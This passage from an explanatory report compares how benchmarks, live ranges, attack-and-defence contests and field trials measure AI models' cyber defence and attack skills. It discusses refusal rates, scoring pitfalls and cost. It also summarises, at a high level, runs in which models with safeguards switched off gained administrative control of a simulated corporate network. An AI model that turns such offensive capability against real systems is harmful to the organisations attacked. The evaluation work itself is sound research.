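The stronger models found more flaws but had lower precision, because they also reported more false ones. One model noticed that two applications could in theory share a cache and reported this as a security flaw without checking whether it could really happen. Weaker models such as Gemini 3.6 Flash tended to stop after one or two ideas, which kept their precision higher.

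In another part of dfbench, the model receives a list of known flaws and a later version of the code, and must identify which flaws remain. Models that reasoned for longer were worse at recognising repairs, because their reasoning led them to conclude that something must still be wrong. This matters to anyone planning to replace the human reviewer in step 6 with a model.

depthfirst sells security tools and includes its own model, dfs-large1, in the comparison. It also wrote the test, chose the examples and ran most of the models in its own harness, and outsiders can't check the private examples. Its tests had no refusals either, because it used the developers' programmes for vetted defenders.

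#### CyberStrike

CyberStrike is a test from Turing, a company whose research lab builds tests and training data for AI models. Turing's *Announcing CyberStrike* (2026) describes 200 tasks written by security professionals, of which 120 are defensive, 68 are attacks and 12 are incident investigations. Most of the defensive tasks concern web applications, which PatchBench and CyberGym barely cover.

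In a defensive task, the model has to repair the source code. Hidden tests then attack the repaired program and check that legitimate users can still do what they should. The model must pass all of them to score. These were the results on 21 August 2026, from three runs of each task in the same harness:

| Model | Defensive tasks | Investigations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 33% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 22% |
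| Grok 4.5 | 16% | 6% |
| GPT-5.5 Cyber | 15% | 17% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 9% | 8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 2% | 5% |

Turing leaves refusals out of these figures, but counting them would change the defensive scores little because nearly all of them were on attack tasks. The investigation scores come from only 12 tasks, on which the top two models differ by about three runs.

The most common failure in defensive work was an incomplete patch, which closed the reported hole but left a related one open. Shen and colleagues found much the same in C and C++ code. Of the Codex patches that stopped the original crash but failed a later check, half were incomplete repairs at the point of the crash. This problem appeared in both a university test and a company test, on different kinds of software, so it is one of the better-supported findings about how models repair code.

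All-or-nothing scoring may understate how useful the models are to a programmer working with them. In one task, GPT-5.5 Cyber passed at least 95% of the weighted checks in all three runs but scored zero each time because it left out two protective settings on a login cookie. Zero is a fair score for a patch that goes straight into use, but a human reviewer who noticed the missing settings could add them in a minute.

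Turing has a commercial reason to publish a hard test, because its products include training data and it argues that each type of failure calls for a different change to training or system design. It has also released the tasks publicly, which carries the usual risk that models will be trained on them.

The leading model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was also inconsistent. It solved 41 of the 200 tasks in all three runs and another 44 in only one or two. Repeated runs would therefore solve many more tasks, but the automatic checks a company could use to select the good patches let many bad ones through.

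## Defending a live network against an active attacker

A live test puts a defender and an attacker on the same running network, so the situation can change while the defender works, unlike the code in a repair test. The network is usually a cyber range, a simulated network for practice or testing. If the parcel company's responder locks the depot manager's account, the intruder can keep using the password from the configuration file. If the responder spends an hour working out exactly what happened, the customer database may be gone by then. Disconnecting the file server is the fastest way to stop the copying, but the depots may need it to print the morning's labels. A recorded intrusion can't test these decisions, because nothing the defender does changes what the attacker does next.

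### What to measure

A live test can measure:

- time to detect, from the intruder's first action to the defender's first correct report;
- time to contain, from the first action until the intruder can do no more harm;
- damage done, such as the share of customer records that the intruder copied;
- services kept running, meaning the share of the time in which staff and customers could do their normal work.

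Suppose the intruder starts copying the database at 02:14 and needs 46 minutes at a steady speed. Two defenders respond differently:

| | Defender A | Defender B |
|---|---|---|
| Reports the theft | 02:20 | 02:15 |
| Stops the theft | 02:31 | 02:16 |
| Action | Disconnects the file server | Disconnects the whole company |
| Share of the database copied | 37% | 4% |
| Disruption | One server down for 3 hours | Everything down for 6 hours |

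Defender B is faster and loses less data, and a company with very sensitive records might accept the outage. But both defenders will also act on false alarms. Suppose each gets one false alarm a month and responds as it would to a real theft. Over two years with one real theft, A would take the file server down for a total of 75 hours, and B would shut the company down for 150. A test that lasts an hour and always includes an attack can't show how much downtime false alarms cause. The evaluator also needs to test the defenders over long periods without an attack, with simulated staff at work.

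Average detection time can mislead because it leaves out the attacks a defender misses. A defender that notices only two attacks out of ten, each after one minute, looks faster than one that notices all ten, each after five minutes. The share of attacks detected within ten minutes is a fairer comparison, with 20% for the first defender and 100% for the second.

The evaluator also needs some runs without a defender, because an attacker may fail even when nobody is defending. *Large Language Models are Autonomous Cyber Defenders* (2025), a study in a simulated network, included runs in which the defenders did nothing. It also had simulated users, and one version of the attacker focused on degrading the services they relied on.

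### Two agents and a commercial security product

Prinos and Brush (2026), in *Closing the Sim-to-Real Gap*, used software that companies buy. Their network had eight computers, seven of them running Windows, and was based on a public practice lab called Game of Active Directory. The attacker was NodeZero, a commercial product from Horizon3.ai that runs authorised test attacks without human direction. Microsoft Defender XDR, an endpoint detection and response (EDR) product, protected the computers. EDR products watch individual computers for signs of attack and can block suspicious actions.

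The researchers compared two defence agents. One ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, a general-purpose model, and the other on Foundation-Sec-8B, a small open-weight security model from Cisco. Each trial went as follows:

1. NodeZero attacked the network with all the optional protections off.
2. The agent received the records of the attack and chose which of Defender's protections to change.
3. A control program applied the changes.
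4. NodeZero attacked again, and the cycle repeated until the program had no more suitable protections to offer.

The agents therefore worked only between attacks, and nothing but Microsoft's own product responded during an attack. The study tests how well an agent hardens a network against an attack it has just seen, but provides little evidence of how well the agent would contain an intruder.

#### Putting a price on a defensive action

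Each protection could be off, set to log suspicious actions, or set to block them. Blocking can stop legitimate software, so Microsoft advises companies to log for 30 days and sort out the false alarms before they start blocking. Prinos and Brush reflected this advice in how much of an agent's budget each change used. The agent had 0.66 per round. Switching a protection straight from off to blocking used 0.33, switching from logging to blocking used 0.20, and backing out used 0.02 to 0.04. In one round, the agent could therefore switch two protections from off to blocking, or three from logging to blocking.

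Putting prices on defences is a sensible way to stop an agent from turning them all on, which would probably look excellent in a test without users. But the prices are assumptions. Nobody was doing ordinary work on the network, so the study couldn't measure whether the agents' choices would have interrupted such work.

#### What the agents chose and what it achieved

The researchers ran four pairs of trials, with 20 attacks over nine days. In six of the eight trials, the agents settled on the same three protections. Two guard the passwords that Windows keeps in memory, and the third blocks a common way of running commands on other machines. The Claude agent started with the same two protections every time. The Cisco agent varied more, and in one trial it left every protection off.

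Defender logged 4,758 blocks in the 16 attacks after the baselines, and only 51 of them, about 1%, came from rules that the agents had turned on. The rest came from an automatic part of Defender that restricts an account when its activity looks like an attack, which the agents could not control. The agents' true share may be somewhat higher, because the count covers only two of the three protections.

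The automatic part also varied enormously between attacks. These are the numbers of automatic blocks, of the two kinds that the researchers compared, in the first and last attack of each trial:

| Pair | First attack (shared) | Last attack, Claude agent | Last attack, Cisco agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 991 | 305 | 303 |
| 2 | 111 | 387 | 86 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 12 |
| 4 | 71 | 34 | 924 |

In the fourth pair, the Claude agent turned on three protections and automatic blocks fell by half, while the Cisco agent changed nothing and its automatic blocks rose thirteenfold. Ranking the agents by total blocks would have put the Cisco agent far ahead.

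The number of blocks is a poor measure of defence even without this problem. Stopping an intruder at the first step leaves few later steps to block, while an intruder who gets deep into the network and keeps trying can set off hundreds of blocks. NodeZero also takes a somewhat different route each time. The share of computers or passwords the attacker obtained would be a better measure.

#### A product that changes during the test

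The first attacks of pairs 1 and 2 took place two days apart on the same network with the same settings, but one had nine times as many automatic blocks as the other. New kinds of block that neither the researchers nor the agents had configured also appeared during the nine days.

Unresolved alerts from earlier attacks caused some of the trouble. They raised the computers' risk ratings, and in early trials Defender shut down the next attacks before they had produced usable data. After the second pair of trials, the researchers cleared alerts and restrictions between runs. This helped, but they accepted that some drift was unavoidable.

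Defender's records were also hard to interpret. They list a rule's activity at most once an hour for each process (a running program), so one entry can represent several blocks. The rule against password theft fired 55 times, but mostly or entirely on harmless Windows activity (the paper describes it both ways). The rule against remote commands fired mostly on the attacker's activity, and the hourly limit may hide some of the actions it blocked. Prinos and Brush therefore recommend checking the records against the attacker's own log. NodeZero recorded 15 actions that the defences had stopped, and two of them were missing from the Defender records the researchers checked.

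#### Separating the agent from the product

Prinos and Brush recommend reporting the agent's and the product's contributions side by side, and running extra trials with parts of the system switched off. Switching off Defender's automatic responses in every trial would isolate the agent's contribution, but companies get the product with full automation turned on by default.

A fuller design would test all four combinations. Suppose an evaluator runs 20 attacks on each and counts how often the customer database stays safe:

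| | Without the agent | With the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Without the product's automatic responses | 2 of 20 | 9 of 20 |
| With them | 12 of 20 | 14 of 20 |

Adding the agent saves the database seven more times without the product, but only two more times with it. The second figure is the relevant one for a company that already has the product, and with 20 attacks in each group, a gain that small could easily be due to chance. The evaluator should also alternate between the four combinations, so that a change in the product halfway through affects them all equally. At one to two hours per attack, the 80 attacks would take 80 to 160 hours, plus the time to reset the network.

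### Contests in which agents attack and defend at once

In an attack-and-defence contest, each side gets a copy of the same flawed software and must break into the opponent's copy while repairing its own and keeping it running. A successful attacker captures a flag, a hidden string that proves the break-in. Each defender therefore faces an opponent that can react, and the evaluator doesn't have to hire one.

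#### CAIBench

Sanz-Gómez, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)*, describe a collection of tests from Alias Robotics that includes ten such contests. Matches last 20 minutes, and each team has one agent to attack and one to defend. A team earns 100 points for a flag that an ordinary user could read, 200 for one that only an administrator could read, and 13 for each round in which its service works. It loses points for failures. A program checks the services every minute. If each check counts as a round, a service that works throughout earns 260 points, slightly less than the 300 for both flags. A team that neglects its service can therefore win only if its attacks go very well.

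The company's own model, alias1, beat GPT-5 on two machines, tied on four and lost on four. Against Claude Sonnet 4, it won on three, tied on five and lost on two. A tie could mean that both sides defended well or that neither could attack. The researchers' timelines show few successful attacks, which suggests that the attacks were weak. Services still broke down often, so the teams' own changes presumably caused many of the breakdowns.

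Sanz-Gómez and colleagues also report that alias1, in the company's harness, scored more than 2.6 times as many points as the next best system. The comparison is unfair because it uses alias1's best scores from four matches, while each rival's score comes from its one match against alias1. It also covers only the two easiest machines. Averaged over the four matches, alias1 took 69.6% of the points, while the two best rivals each took 42.6% in their matches against it. That is still a clear lead, but the company built the model, the harness and the contests, and the rivals never played one another.

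#### CyberArena's 466 matches

*网络安全的AlphaGo时刻，或从这466场Agent对局开始* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, describes CyberArena, a larger contest that followed in 2026. Researchers from 2077AI, three University of California campuses and other institutions built it. Twelve combinations of model and harness played 466 valid matches.

A match has three rounds of 20 minutes. New flags appear in each round and old ones expire, but a side's patches stay in place. A defender may rewrite the code or restart the service, but it loses points if separate checks detect that it has switched the service off or blocked all traffic. Each of the 40 challenges has its own check that the software still works. The score gives equal weight to the rounds in which a side captured a flag, the rounds in which it protected its own, and the availability of its service.

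GPT-5.6 Sol came first with 78.6 points, followed by Claude Opus 5 with 73.8 and the open-weight GLM-5.3 with 68.5. The other nine models scored between 56.3 and 67.1. The order of the top two is uncertain because Opus 5 won three of their eight direct matches, lost two and drew three, and it came first under a simpler ranking method.

The systems' attack and defence abilities correlated strongly (r = 0.85), so the combined score is a better guide to defence than it might seem. But skill at exploiting a particular type of flaw didn't reliably go with skill at defending against it, except in cryptography.

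Speed seems to have mattered a lot. In the first round, GPT-5.6 Sol took a median of 2.3 minutes to make its first patch, while the other systems' medians ranged from 3.9 to 12.3 minutes. When GPT-5.6 Sol lost a flag in one round, it lost another in the next round 44% of the time, compared with an average of 62% for the other systems.

One match shows how a more thorough defender can lose. GPT-5.6 Sol captured its opponent's flag after 0.7 minutes and patched its own service after 1.2 minutes. It then tested the patch with its own attack and repaired a similar flaw. The opponent, Claude Opus 4.8, had found the same flaw and two variants, but it held back all three repairs and installed them together after 18.9 minutes, long after its flag had been captured. In the repair tests, by contrast, incomplete patches were the usual problem. A real defender could install a quick, narrow repair and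 follow it with a complete one. A live test can reward this approach, while a single patch score can't.

GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.3 had all solved the same 30 challenges when nobody was defending the software. By the third round of the matches, when opponents were defending it, they captured the flags in those challenges 52%, 37% and 35% of the time, respectively. Patching probably explains much of the drop, but the agents also had to defend their own services in the same 20 minutes.

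### Why a score depends on the opponent

机器之心 compares CyberArena's scores to Elo ratings in chess, which measure strength relative to other players. The simpler method that the researchers used as a check, the Bradley–Terry model, makes this easy to see. It gives every player a strength and estimates the chance that A beats B as:

A's strength ÷ (A's strength + B's strength)

A defender with a strength of 3 is predicted to beat an attacker with a strength of 1 in 75% of matches, and an attacker with a strength of 9 in 25%. Doubling every strength doesn't change the predictions, so the ratings could stay the same even if all the systems in a contest became equally better at attack and defence. These ratings can show which of two models defends better against a given group of opponents, but not whether either is good enough for the parcel company.

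*Bounded Reasoning* (2026) compared several learning defenders on small simulated networks, some against attackers that acted randomly and some against attackers that learned. The results depended more on the type of attacker than on the type of defender.

The formula also assumes that one number can describe a player. If a defender is excellent at repairing websites but very poor at handling stolen passwords, its rating will depend on which kind of attack its opponents prefer. Evaluators can partly solve this by reporting results against several named attackers, from a simple script to the strongest agent available, and giving the worst result as well as the average.

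Human attackers would widen the range of opponents. In the Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, which Anthropic lists among the contests Claude entered in 2025, a team working for the organisers attacks the defending teams live. People can improvise in ways that an automated product may not, but they tire, learn from one match to the next and never attack in quite the same way twice, which makes fair comparisons harder.

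### What the UK institute's ranges leave out

The UK AI Security Institute's ranges are among the best-known live tests of AI models, but they test attack rather than defense. The ranges the institute used to test Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had no active defenders or defensive tools, and no penalty for setting off alerts, according to statements quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's 2026 article *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*. The institute said it therefore couldn't tell whether the model would succeed against well-defended systems. It planned to add endpoint detection and incident response in real time.

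In December the institute published results from Zero Energy, a range that has automated endpoint protection but still no responders. It simulates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. The US security company SpecterOps helped build the range, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review its design. The institute did not plant a route for the attacker to find. The model starts with access to the network but no account in the company's Windows domains, and has to gain administrative control of the research systems.

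Help Net Security reports that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, and a mistake in the range's network settings gave the models a better starting position than the institute intended.

This result is strong evidence of attacking skill, but it reveals very little about how well a model, or anyone else, can defend. The median run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and GPT-6 Astra 42.6 hours. A security operations centre would have had that long to notice the attack. A single well-chosen response, such as isolating a computer, might have ended the attack or made the model try another route. The National Cyber Security Centre's deputy chief technology officer cautioned that the result doesn't show that a model could evade a capable security team.

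RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* also recommends including people or systems in these tests that can detect and counter an attack, but warns that this makes a test much more complex and expensive. Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) argue in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* that static ranges offer less and less resistance to AI attackers. Their alternative, according to Prinos and Brush, has AI defenders that harden the network with open-source security tools.

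The Zero Energy range could become a good test of defence. Both Astra models succeeded in every completed run without responders, so an evaluator could add a defending model, keep everything else the same and count how often the attack fails. The evaluator would first have to correct the network mistake and repeat the undefended runs. They would also have to add simulated staff who use the network, because the range has no real users and a defender could otherwise win by disconnecting everything.

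## Attack and defence scores side by side

In the CyberArena contest, the systems that attacked well mostly defended well too. The link is less clear in tests that score attack and defence separately, because the best attacker and the best defender are often different models, and many of the strongest models refuse attack tasks.

### Cisco's Sec-ACE

*Sec-ACE* (Yang and Karbasi, 2026) describes an open benchmark from Cisco, which sells network and security products. The benchmark has 1,294 tasks, including 850 capture-the-flag (CTF) puzzles, in which a model proves success by recovering a hidden string. *GPT-6 пошла в атаку, Claude заняла оборону* (Antipov, 2026) lists the leading models, and *資安代理人防禦成效難量化 開源基準Sec-ACE測評出爐* (商傳媒, 2026) dates the results to 10 November.

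| Tasks | How Cisco grades them | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| 850 CTF puzzles | Exact hidden string | GPT-6 Cyber, 78.9% |
| 229 live vulnerable systems | Hidden string or completed objective | GPT-6 Cyber, 86.9% |
| 37 investigations with 325 questions | Answer key | Claude Opus 5.5, 76.6% |
| 178 repairs | Verdict of a second model | Claude Fable 5.1, 74.7% |

The puzzles come from competitions held between 2023 and 2026. The live systems reproduce 97 real flaws, including the one used to steal data from the credit agency Equifax in 2017. In the investigations, models search Windows telemetry, reconstruct what an intruder did and analyse phishing campaigns. The repair tasks cover flaws with public advisories, about 40 of them in software for building or running AI systems.

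Cisco treats the puzzles as attack tasks, but some of them involve digital forensics, an investigator's skill, so the line between attack and defence isn't exact. The repair score also depends on a model's assessment of each patch. Cisco separately reports whether a known attack still works and whether the project's tests pass, where such checks exist.

Cisco tested 28 models, and none led in all four groups. Ten have no attack scores, eight of them because their providers refused or don't serve attack tasks. Those ten hold seven of the eight best defence scores, so attack and defence can be compared for only one of the eight best defenders.

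The results can't establish that GPT-6 specialises in attack and Claude in defence, as Antipov's headline suggests. The best defenders may also be excellent attackers whose developers have blocked attack tasks for that reason. The existing attack scores also partly reflect how willing each model was to attempt the tasks, since 商傳媒 reports that models refused live-system tasks to varying degrees.

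The investigation average also includes weaker results on questions about hunting for threats in Windows telemetry, where the best score was only 64.3%, according to Antipov.

Yang and Karbasi quote a Stanford professor who says benchmarks should be maintained independently of model developers. But Cisco is a model developer, and its Foundation-Sec-8B was one of the two models in Prinos and Brush's live-network study. Cisco has published the code and tasks, so others can repeat the tests.

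### What happens when refusals count as failures

Kassianik and colleagues ran models on both BOTS v1 (the two recorded intrusions from Splunk) and Cybench (39 CTF challenges from four competitions). They used the same basic harness for both and changed only the tools. Each model made three attempts at every Cybench challenge, usually 117 in all. A refusal ended the attempt and counted as a failure.

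The fourth column below leaves out the refused attempts. It comes from simple arithmetic on the published figures.

| Model | Cybench score | Refused attempts | Cybench score without refusals | BOTS v1 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 94.1% | 7 | 100% | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 86.4% | 0 | 86% | 73.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 79.5% | 10 | 87% | 83.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76.2% | 5 | 79% | 93.9% |
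| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65.8% | 39 | 99% | 92.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 43.9% | 0 | 44% | 77.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.4% | 106 | 100% | 91.4% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0% | 117 | none left | 88.4% |

GPT-5.6 Sol solved all 11 challenges that it didn't refuse, but its attack score is very low when refusals count as failures. Across the seven models that solved anything on Cybench, the correlation between attack and defence scores is −0.35 when refusals count as failures and +0.38 when they don't. Seven models are too few for either figure to mean much, but how the evaluator treats refusals can determine whether the data suggest that attack and defence skills conflict or go together.

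Leaving refusals out doesn't reveal a model's true skill either. Sol may have refused the challenges that looked most like real attacks, and these may also have been harder. Kassianik and colleagues similarly attribute Fable 5's 0% to its filters rather than a lack of ability.

Fable 5 refused every attempt on Cybench, which tests attack, but refusals affected only 5 of its 93 attempts on BOTS v1, which tests defence. The two counts aren't quite comparable, because Fable 5 sometimes scored points on BOTS v1 despite a refusal.

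GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 give the cleanest comparison because both seldom refused. GPT-5.5 scored 18 points higher on attack, but Opus 4.8 scored 13 points higher on defence. This is reasonable evidence that a model that is better at attack isn't always better at defence. However, both tests were public long before these models came out, so differences in which answers each model had memorised could explain some of the reversal.

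### How the rankings change with cost

Most attempts in the study had a spending limit of $2.10, which the models weren't told about, and any attempt that exceeded it counted as a failure. The cost includes the model's own computing and paid lookups, such as web searches at half a cent each and records of a web address's past owners at up to $1.29. It excludes the system that stores the logs and the time an analyst spends checking answers.

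On attack, GPT-5.5 had the highest score and cost $1.16 per solved challenge. DeepSeek V4 Flash cost less, at $1.03, when the researchers counted only the challenges it solved for $0.80 or less. On that count it scored 76.1%, almost the same as Opus 4.8, at about a third of the cost per solution. GPT-5.6 Sol appears cheapest, at $0.42, because refusing costs almost nothing. Cost per solution can therefore be misleading when a model attempts very little.

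On defence, Opus 4.8 scored highest and was also the cheapest, at $2.98 per 1,000 points (the maximum score was 10,300). Luna cost $3.44 per 1,000 points, less than Terra ($3.55) and Sol ($4.70), though both scored higher than Luna. GPT-5.5, the best attacker, cost $6.76, more than twice as much as Opus 4.8.

The Cybench figures for cost per solved challenge seem to be about three times too high. Opus 4.8 cost $94.58 in total. This must cover all 117 attempts, because spread over only 39 it would average $2.43 per attempt, which is above the limit. The study divides the total by 29.7, the average number of challenges solved per round of 39. Dividing by the 89 successful attempts gives about $1.06 instead of $3.18. The ranking stays the same because the method inflates every model's figure by the same factor.

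A larger budget also raised attack scores more than defence scores. Raising the limit from $0.80 to $2.10 added 10 points to DeepSeek V4 Flash's score on Cybench, an attack test, while doubling its budget on BOTS v1, a defence test, added less than one point. Giving models larger budgets on both kinds of test could therefore widen the apparent gap in favour of attack.

Analyst time, which is missing from these comparisons, may matter more to a SOC than any of these differences. GPT-5.5 cost at most $1.82 per question on BOTS v1. If an analyst costs $60 an hour, five minutes of checking costs $5. A more expensive model that needs less checking could easily be worth it.

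Models that cost more to run don't always score higher. On Sec-ACE's puzzles, the average cost per task ranged from 6 cents to $3.84 across models. Antipov reports that GPT-6 Luna, the cheapest, solved 63.4% of the puzzles and beat the three most expensive models.

### Combining attack and defence in one number

An earlier test shows what can go wrong when evaluators average everything. Zhang, Côté and colleagues (2025), in *DefenderBench*, tested models on several kinds of task:

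- taking over two simulated networks, scored by the share of machines captured;
- identifying malicious messages, phishing websites and flawed code, scored by F1, which combines precision and recall;
- answering multiple-choice questions about threat intelligence, also scored by F1;
- repairing 240 flawed pieces of code, scored by how closely the result resembles the human repair.

The DefenderBench score is the plain average of the scores on these tasks. If each of the eight data sets counts once, a quarter of the score comes from taking over networks, so a model could improve its score by becoming a better attacker. The score also includes the quiz, although Sanz-Gómez and colleagues found that knowledge of security doesn't imply an ability to attack or defend.

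Another problem with the repair measure is that a model could score well for resemblance by returning the flawed code unchanged, because many repairs change only a few lines. The researchers used the unchanged code as their baseline.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the highest average score on DefenderBench, 81.65, and the same model with extended reasoning averaged 78.40. The averages don't show whether the lower score came from the attack, defence or quiz tasks. Newer models have long since replaced both, so DefenderBench is now more useful as an example of test design than as a guide to choosing a model.

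#### How an index chooses its weights

Artificial Analysis also has a Cyber Index, which Daws covered as a test of defensive models. The firm's *Capability Indexes Methodology* doesn't list its components or weights, but it explains how the firm builds indexes for six other fields, including law, finance and engineering. The firm runs each component test separately, then combines the scores using weights based on how often each skill appears in real work. In the legal index, legal knowledge counts for 30%, multi-step office work for 25%, and reasoning and avoiding fabrications for 15% each. The remaining 15% covers long documents and the use of business software.

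Weighting tasks by frequency suits security less well than it suits many other jobs. A security operations centre sorts alerts all day and may face a ransomware attack once in several years. A frequency-based index would give most weight to alerts, even though one badly handled ransomware attack could do more damage than years of slow triage. An index weighted by potential damage would rank the skills very differently.

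Suppose the parcel company is choosing between two models. Model X is better at sorting alerts, while model Y is better at the rest:

| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting alerts | 80 | 60 |
| Investigating intrusions | 50 | 60 |
| Repairing flaws | 40 | 65 |
| **Index with weights of 70%, 15% and 15%** | **69.5** | **60.8** |
| **Index with weights of 30%, 35% and 35%** | **55.5** | **61.8** |

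Changing the weights alone can change which model ranks first. If the other two skills share the remaining weight equally, the ranking flips when sorting alerts counts for about 47% of the total. A company that already has good software for sorting alerts would probably do better with model Y, regardless of its published ranking.

The same thing happens with real scores. If an evaluator combined the Cybench and BOTS v1 results, GPT-5.5 would lead if defence counted for less than about 58% of the combined score, and Opus 4.8 would lead if it counted for more.

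A total also hides large differences within a single model. In Raschka's example from Artificial Analysis' general Intelligence Index, Mistral Large 4 has a total of 26.0, but its scores in the four equally weighted categories range from 13.0 for science to 40.6 for knowledge work. Artificial Analysis cautions that its field-specific indexes may not apply directly to every use. Evaluators have good reason to publish component scores, because buyers can then apply their own weights.

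### Why subtracting the scores doesn't give an offence–defence gap

The gap between a model's attack and defence scores is an unreliable measure of the advantage it gives attackers, because the gap depends on which defensive task is counted. *BountyBench* (2025) tested OpenAI's coding tool Codex CLI, running the o3 model. The system exploited 47.5% of the flaws it was told about and patched 90%, but detected only 12.5% when it had to find them itself. Defence is therefore ahead by 42.5 points if it is measured by patching, while attack is ahead by 35 points if defence is measured by detection.

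The harness also affects the scores. The three coding tools did much better at patching than at exploiting, while the researchers' own harness gave more balanced results. Coding tools are built for editing code, so the gap between their patching and exploiting scores may be weak evidence about the underlying models.

*BountyBench* also converts results into dollars, using the rewards that companies had paid for reports of the flaws. Codex CLI with o3 detected flaws worth $3,720 and patched flaws worth $14,152. The dollar amounts reflect that some flaws matter more than others, but companies paid the rewards for finding flaws, so the amounts don't measure the value of a repair.

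Changing the difficulty of the tasks can also reverse the gap. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that GPT-5.5 solved 99% of the UK AI Security Institute's practitioner-level attack tasks and 71.4% of its expert-level ones. It scored 81.0% on BOTS v1. Its attack score is therefore 18 points above its defence score on the practitioner-level tasks, but almost 10 points below it on the expert-level ones.

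A simple formula shows why this happens. Suppose that the chance of success on a task is:

1 ÷ (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))

Now suppose a model's ability is 2 at both attack and defence, and that a later model's is 3 at both. An evaluator has one set of defence tasks and two sets of attack tasks:

| | Earlier model (ability 2) | Later model (ability 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Defence tasks, difficulty 1 | 73% | 88% |
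| Easy attack tasks, difficulty 0 | 88% | 95% |
| Hard attack tasks, difficulty 3 | 27% | 50% |
| **Gap with the easy attack tasks** | **+15 points** | **+7 points** |
| **Gap with the hard attack tasks** | **−46 points** | **−38 points** |

Each model is as good at attack as at defence, yet the table always shows a gap between the two scores. The gap also changes from one model to the next, although attack and defence improved by the same amount. An evaluator would report that defence was catching up if the attack tasks were easy, and that attack was catching up if they were hard.

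Nobody knows in advance how hard each task is. Evaluators can estimate which attack tasks are harder than others by seeing how many models solve each one, but they have no natural way to tell which defence task is exactly as hard as a given attack task. Scoring rules also complicate the comparison, because guessing scores about 25% on a question with four options and almost nothing on a task that requires finding a hidden string.

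*Domain-specific ECI*, from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, describes a better way to compare models across tests. Epoch AI estimates each benchmark's difficulty and how sharply scores rise with ability, then uses these estimates to place models on a common scale. The cyber version includes security benchmarks that aren't in the general index. Epoch AI requires at least two benchmarks in a field before it scores a model there, because a score based on only one would be too noisy.

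Evaluators could use this method to build separate scales for attack and defence. They could then say that a model defends better than most models of its general ability, which would be useful to a buyer. But like CyberArena's ratings, the scales would only compare models with one another.

Human working time is another possible common unit. The UK institute estimates that an expert would take about 20 hours to complete one of its simulated network attacks, which has 32 steps. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.5 completed it in 2 of 10 attempts. Evaluators could also estimate times for investigations and repairs, then compare the longest attack and defence tasks that a model can usually complete. This would be easier to interpret than a difference in percentages, but 20 hours of defending doesn't necessarily offset 20 hours of attacking.

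To measure whether a model helps attackers or defenders more, an evaluator needs one outcome that both sides affect, such as the share of attempted break-ins that succeed on the same network. Suppose 40% of attempts succeed when neither side has the model and 55% succeed when both do. The model then helped attackers more, by 15 percentage points, on that network and with those opponents. The two rates can be subtracted because they measure the same outcome.

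## Trials in working organisations

An organisation that tries a model on its own code, cloud systems or alerts can learn things it couldn't learn from a benchmark, because its staff know whether a flaw was new to them, whether it matters to the business and whether anybody fixed it. If a model reports that a parcel company's portal accepts an empty password, a programmer there can confirm this in minutes and check a month later that the repair is in place.

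Nobody has a complete list of the flaws in a real system. Staff can count the flaws that a model found but not those it missed, so they can estimate its precision but not its recall. In early May 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found a single flaw in curl, a widely used program for transferring data, and nobody could have said at the time whether that was a good result. A community effort then found 18 more, one of them 25 years old, according to SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl*.

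Two independent searches can give a rough estimate of how many flaws remain unfound. Suppose one search finds 40 flaws and another finds 30, including 12 of the first 40. The second search found 30% of the first one's flaws. If it also found 30% of all the flaws, there are about 100 in total. However, two models will tend to find the same easy flaws, which makes this estimate too low.

Field trials usually lack a comparison group. A company that finds 50 flaws in a month with a model might have found 40 without it.

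### The UK government's search of its own code

The UK Government Cyber Coordination Centre's *When AI Leaves the Lab*, a case study from June 2026, describes a month of weekly hackathons across nine government organisations. The centre gave the teams access to leading models and let them build their own tools. The teams searched code that the government had already published, so they could share it with the models' developers with little extra review. The case study mentions Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 as recent advances but doesn't say which models the teams used.

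The teams worked in different ways:

- One passed each project through six AI agents in turn, each of which challenged the previous agent's conclusions. A person then checked every line, confirmed whether outsiders could reach the flaw and removed false alarms.
- Another ran conventional scanners and gave the results to a model as leads. The model also looked for ways to combine several flaws into one attack.
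- A third turned an audit of hundreds of services into five sets of reusable instructions for Claude.

Together they reported 407 findings and spent £13,000 on tokens, the units developers use to charge for a model. One serious flaw was in the code behind a key digital service. An automatic job ran whenever somebody posted a specially formatted comment on a proposed change to the code, and it inserted text from the comment into a command. An outsider could have run their own program on the machine running the job and perhaps stolen the credentials that control the project. The organisations repaired all the critical weaknesses and found no sign that anyone had exploited any of the findings.

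The case study is good evidence that models can find serious flaws in working government services and that staff can get them repaired, but it is much weaker evidence of how well the models performed. The 407 findings include some that the organisations already knew about and had protected against, and the case study doesn't report how many were new, how many were serious or how many candidate findings staff rejected. The team that started with scanners could have shown what the model added by publishing the scanners' results separately.

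The tokens cost about £32 per finding, excluding staff time. If an engineer costs £60 an hour and takes half an hour to check a finding, checking adds £30, about as much as the tokens.

Most of the problems also arose in checking. Agents produced candidates far faster than people could check them. Poorly planned runs wasted tokens on unimportant code, and weak filtering left the work to already stretched security teams. Confirmed flaws then had to go through the usual process for approving and installing patches. The centre concluded that the structure around a model matters more than the choice of model. That fits the earlier evidence about harnesses, but the case study includes no results by model or team.

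The centre plans a second phase with more departments and unpublished code. It could create a comparison group with little extra effort by choosing at random which departments start first and counting the flaws each group finds before the second group starts.

### A two-week search for misconfigurations

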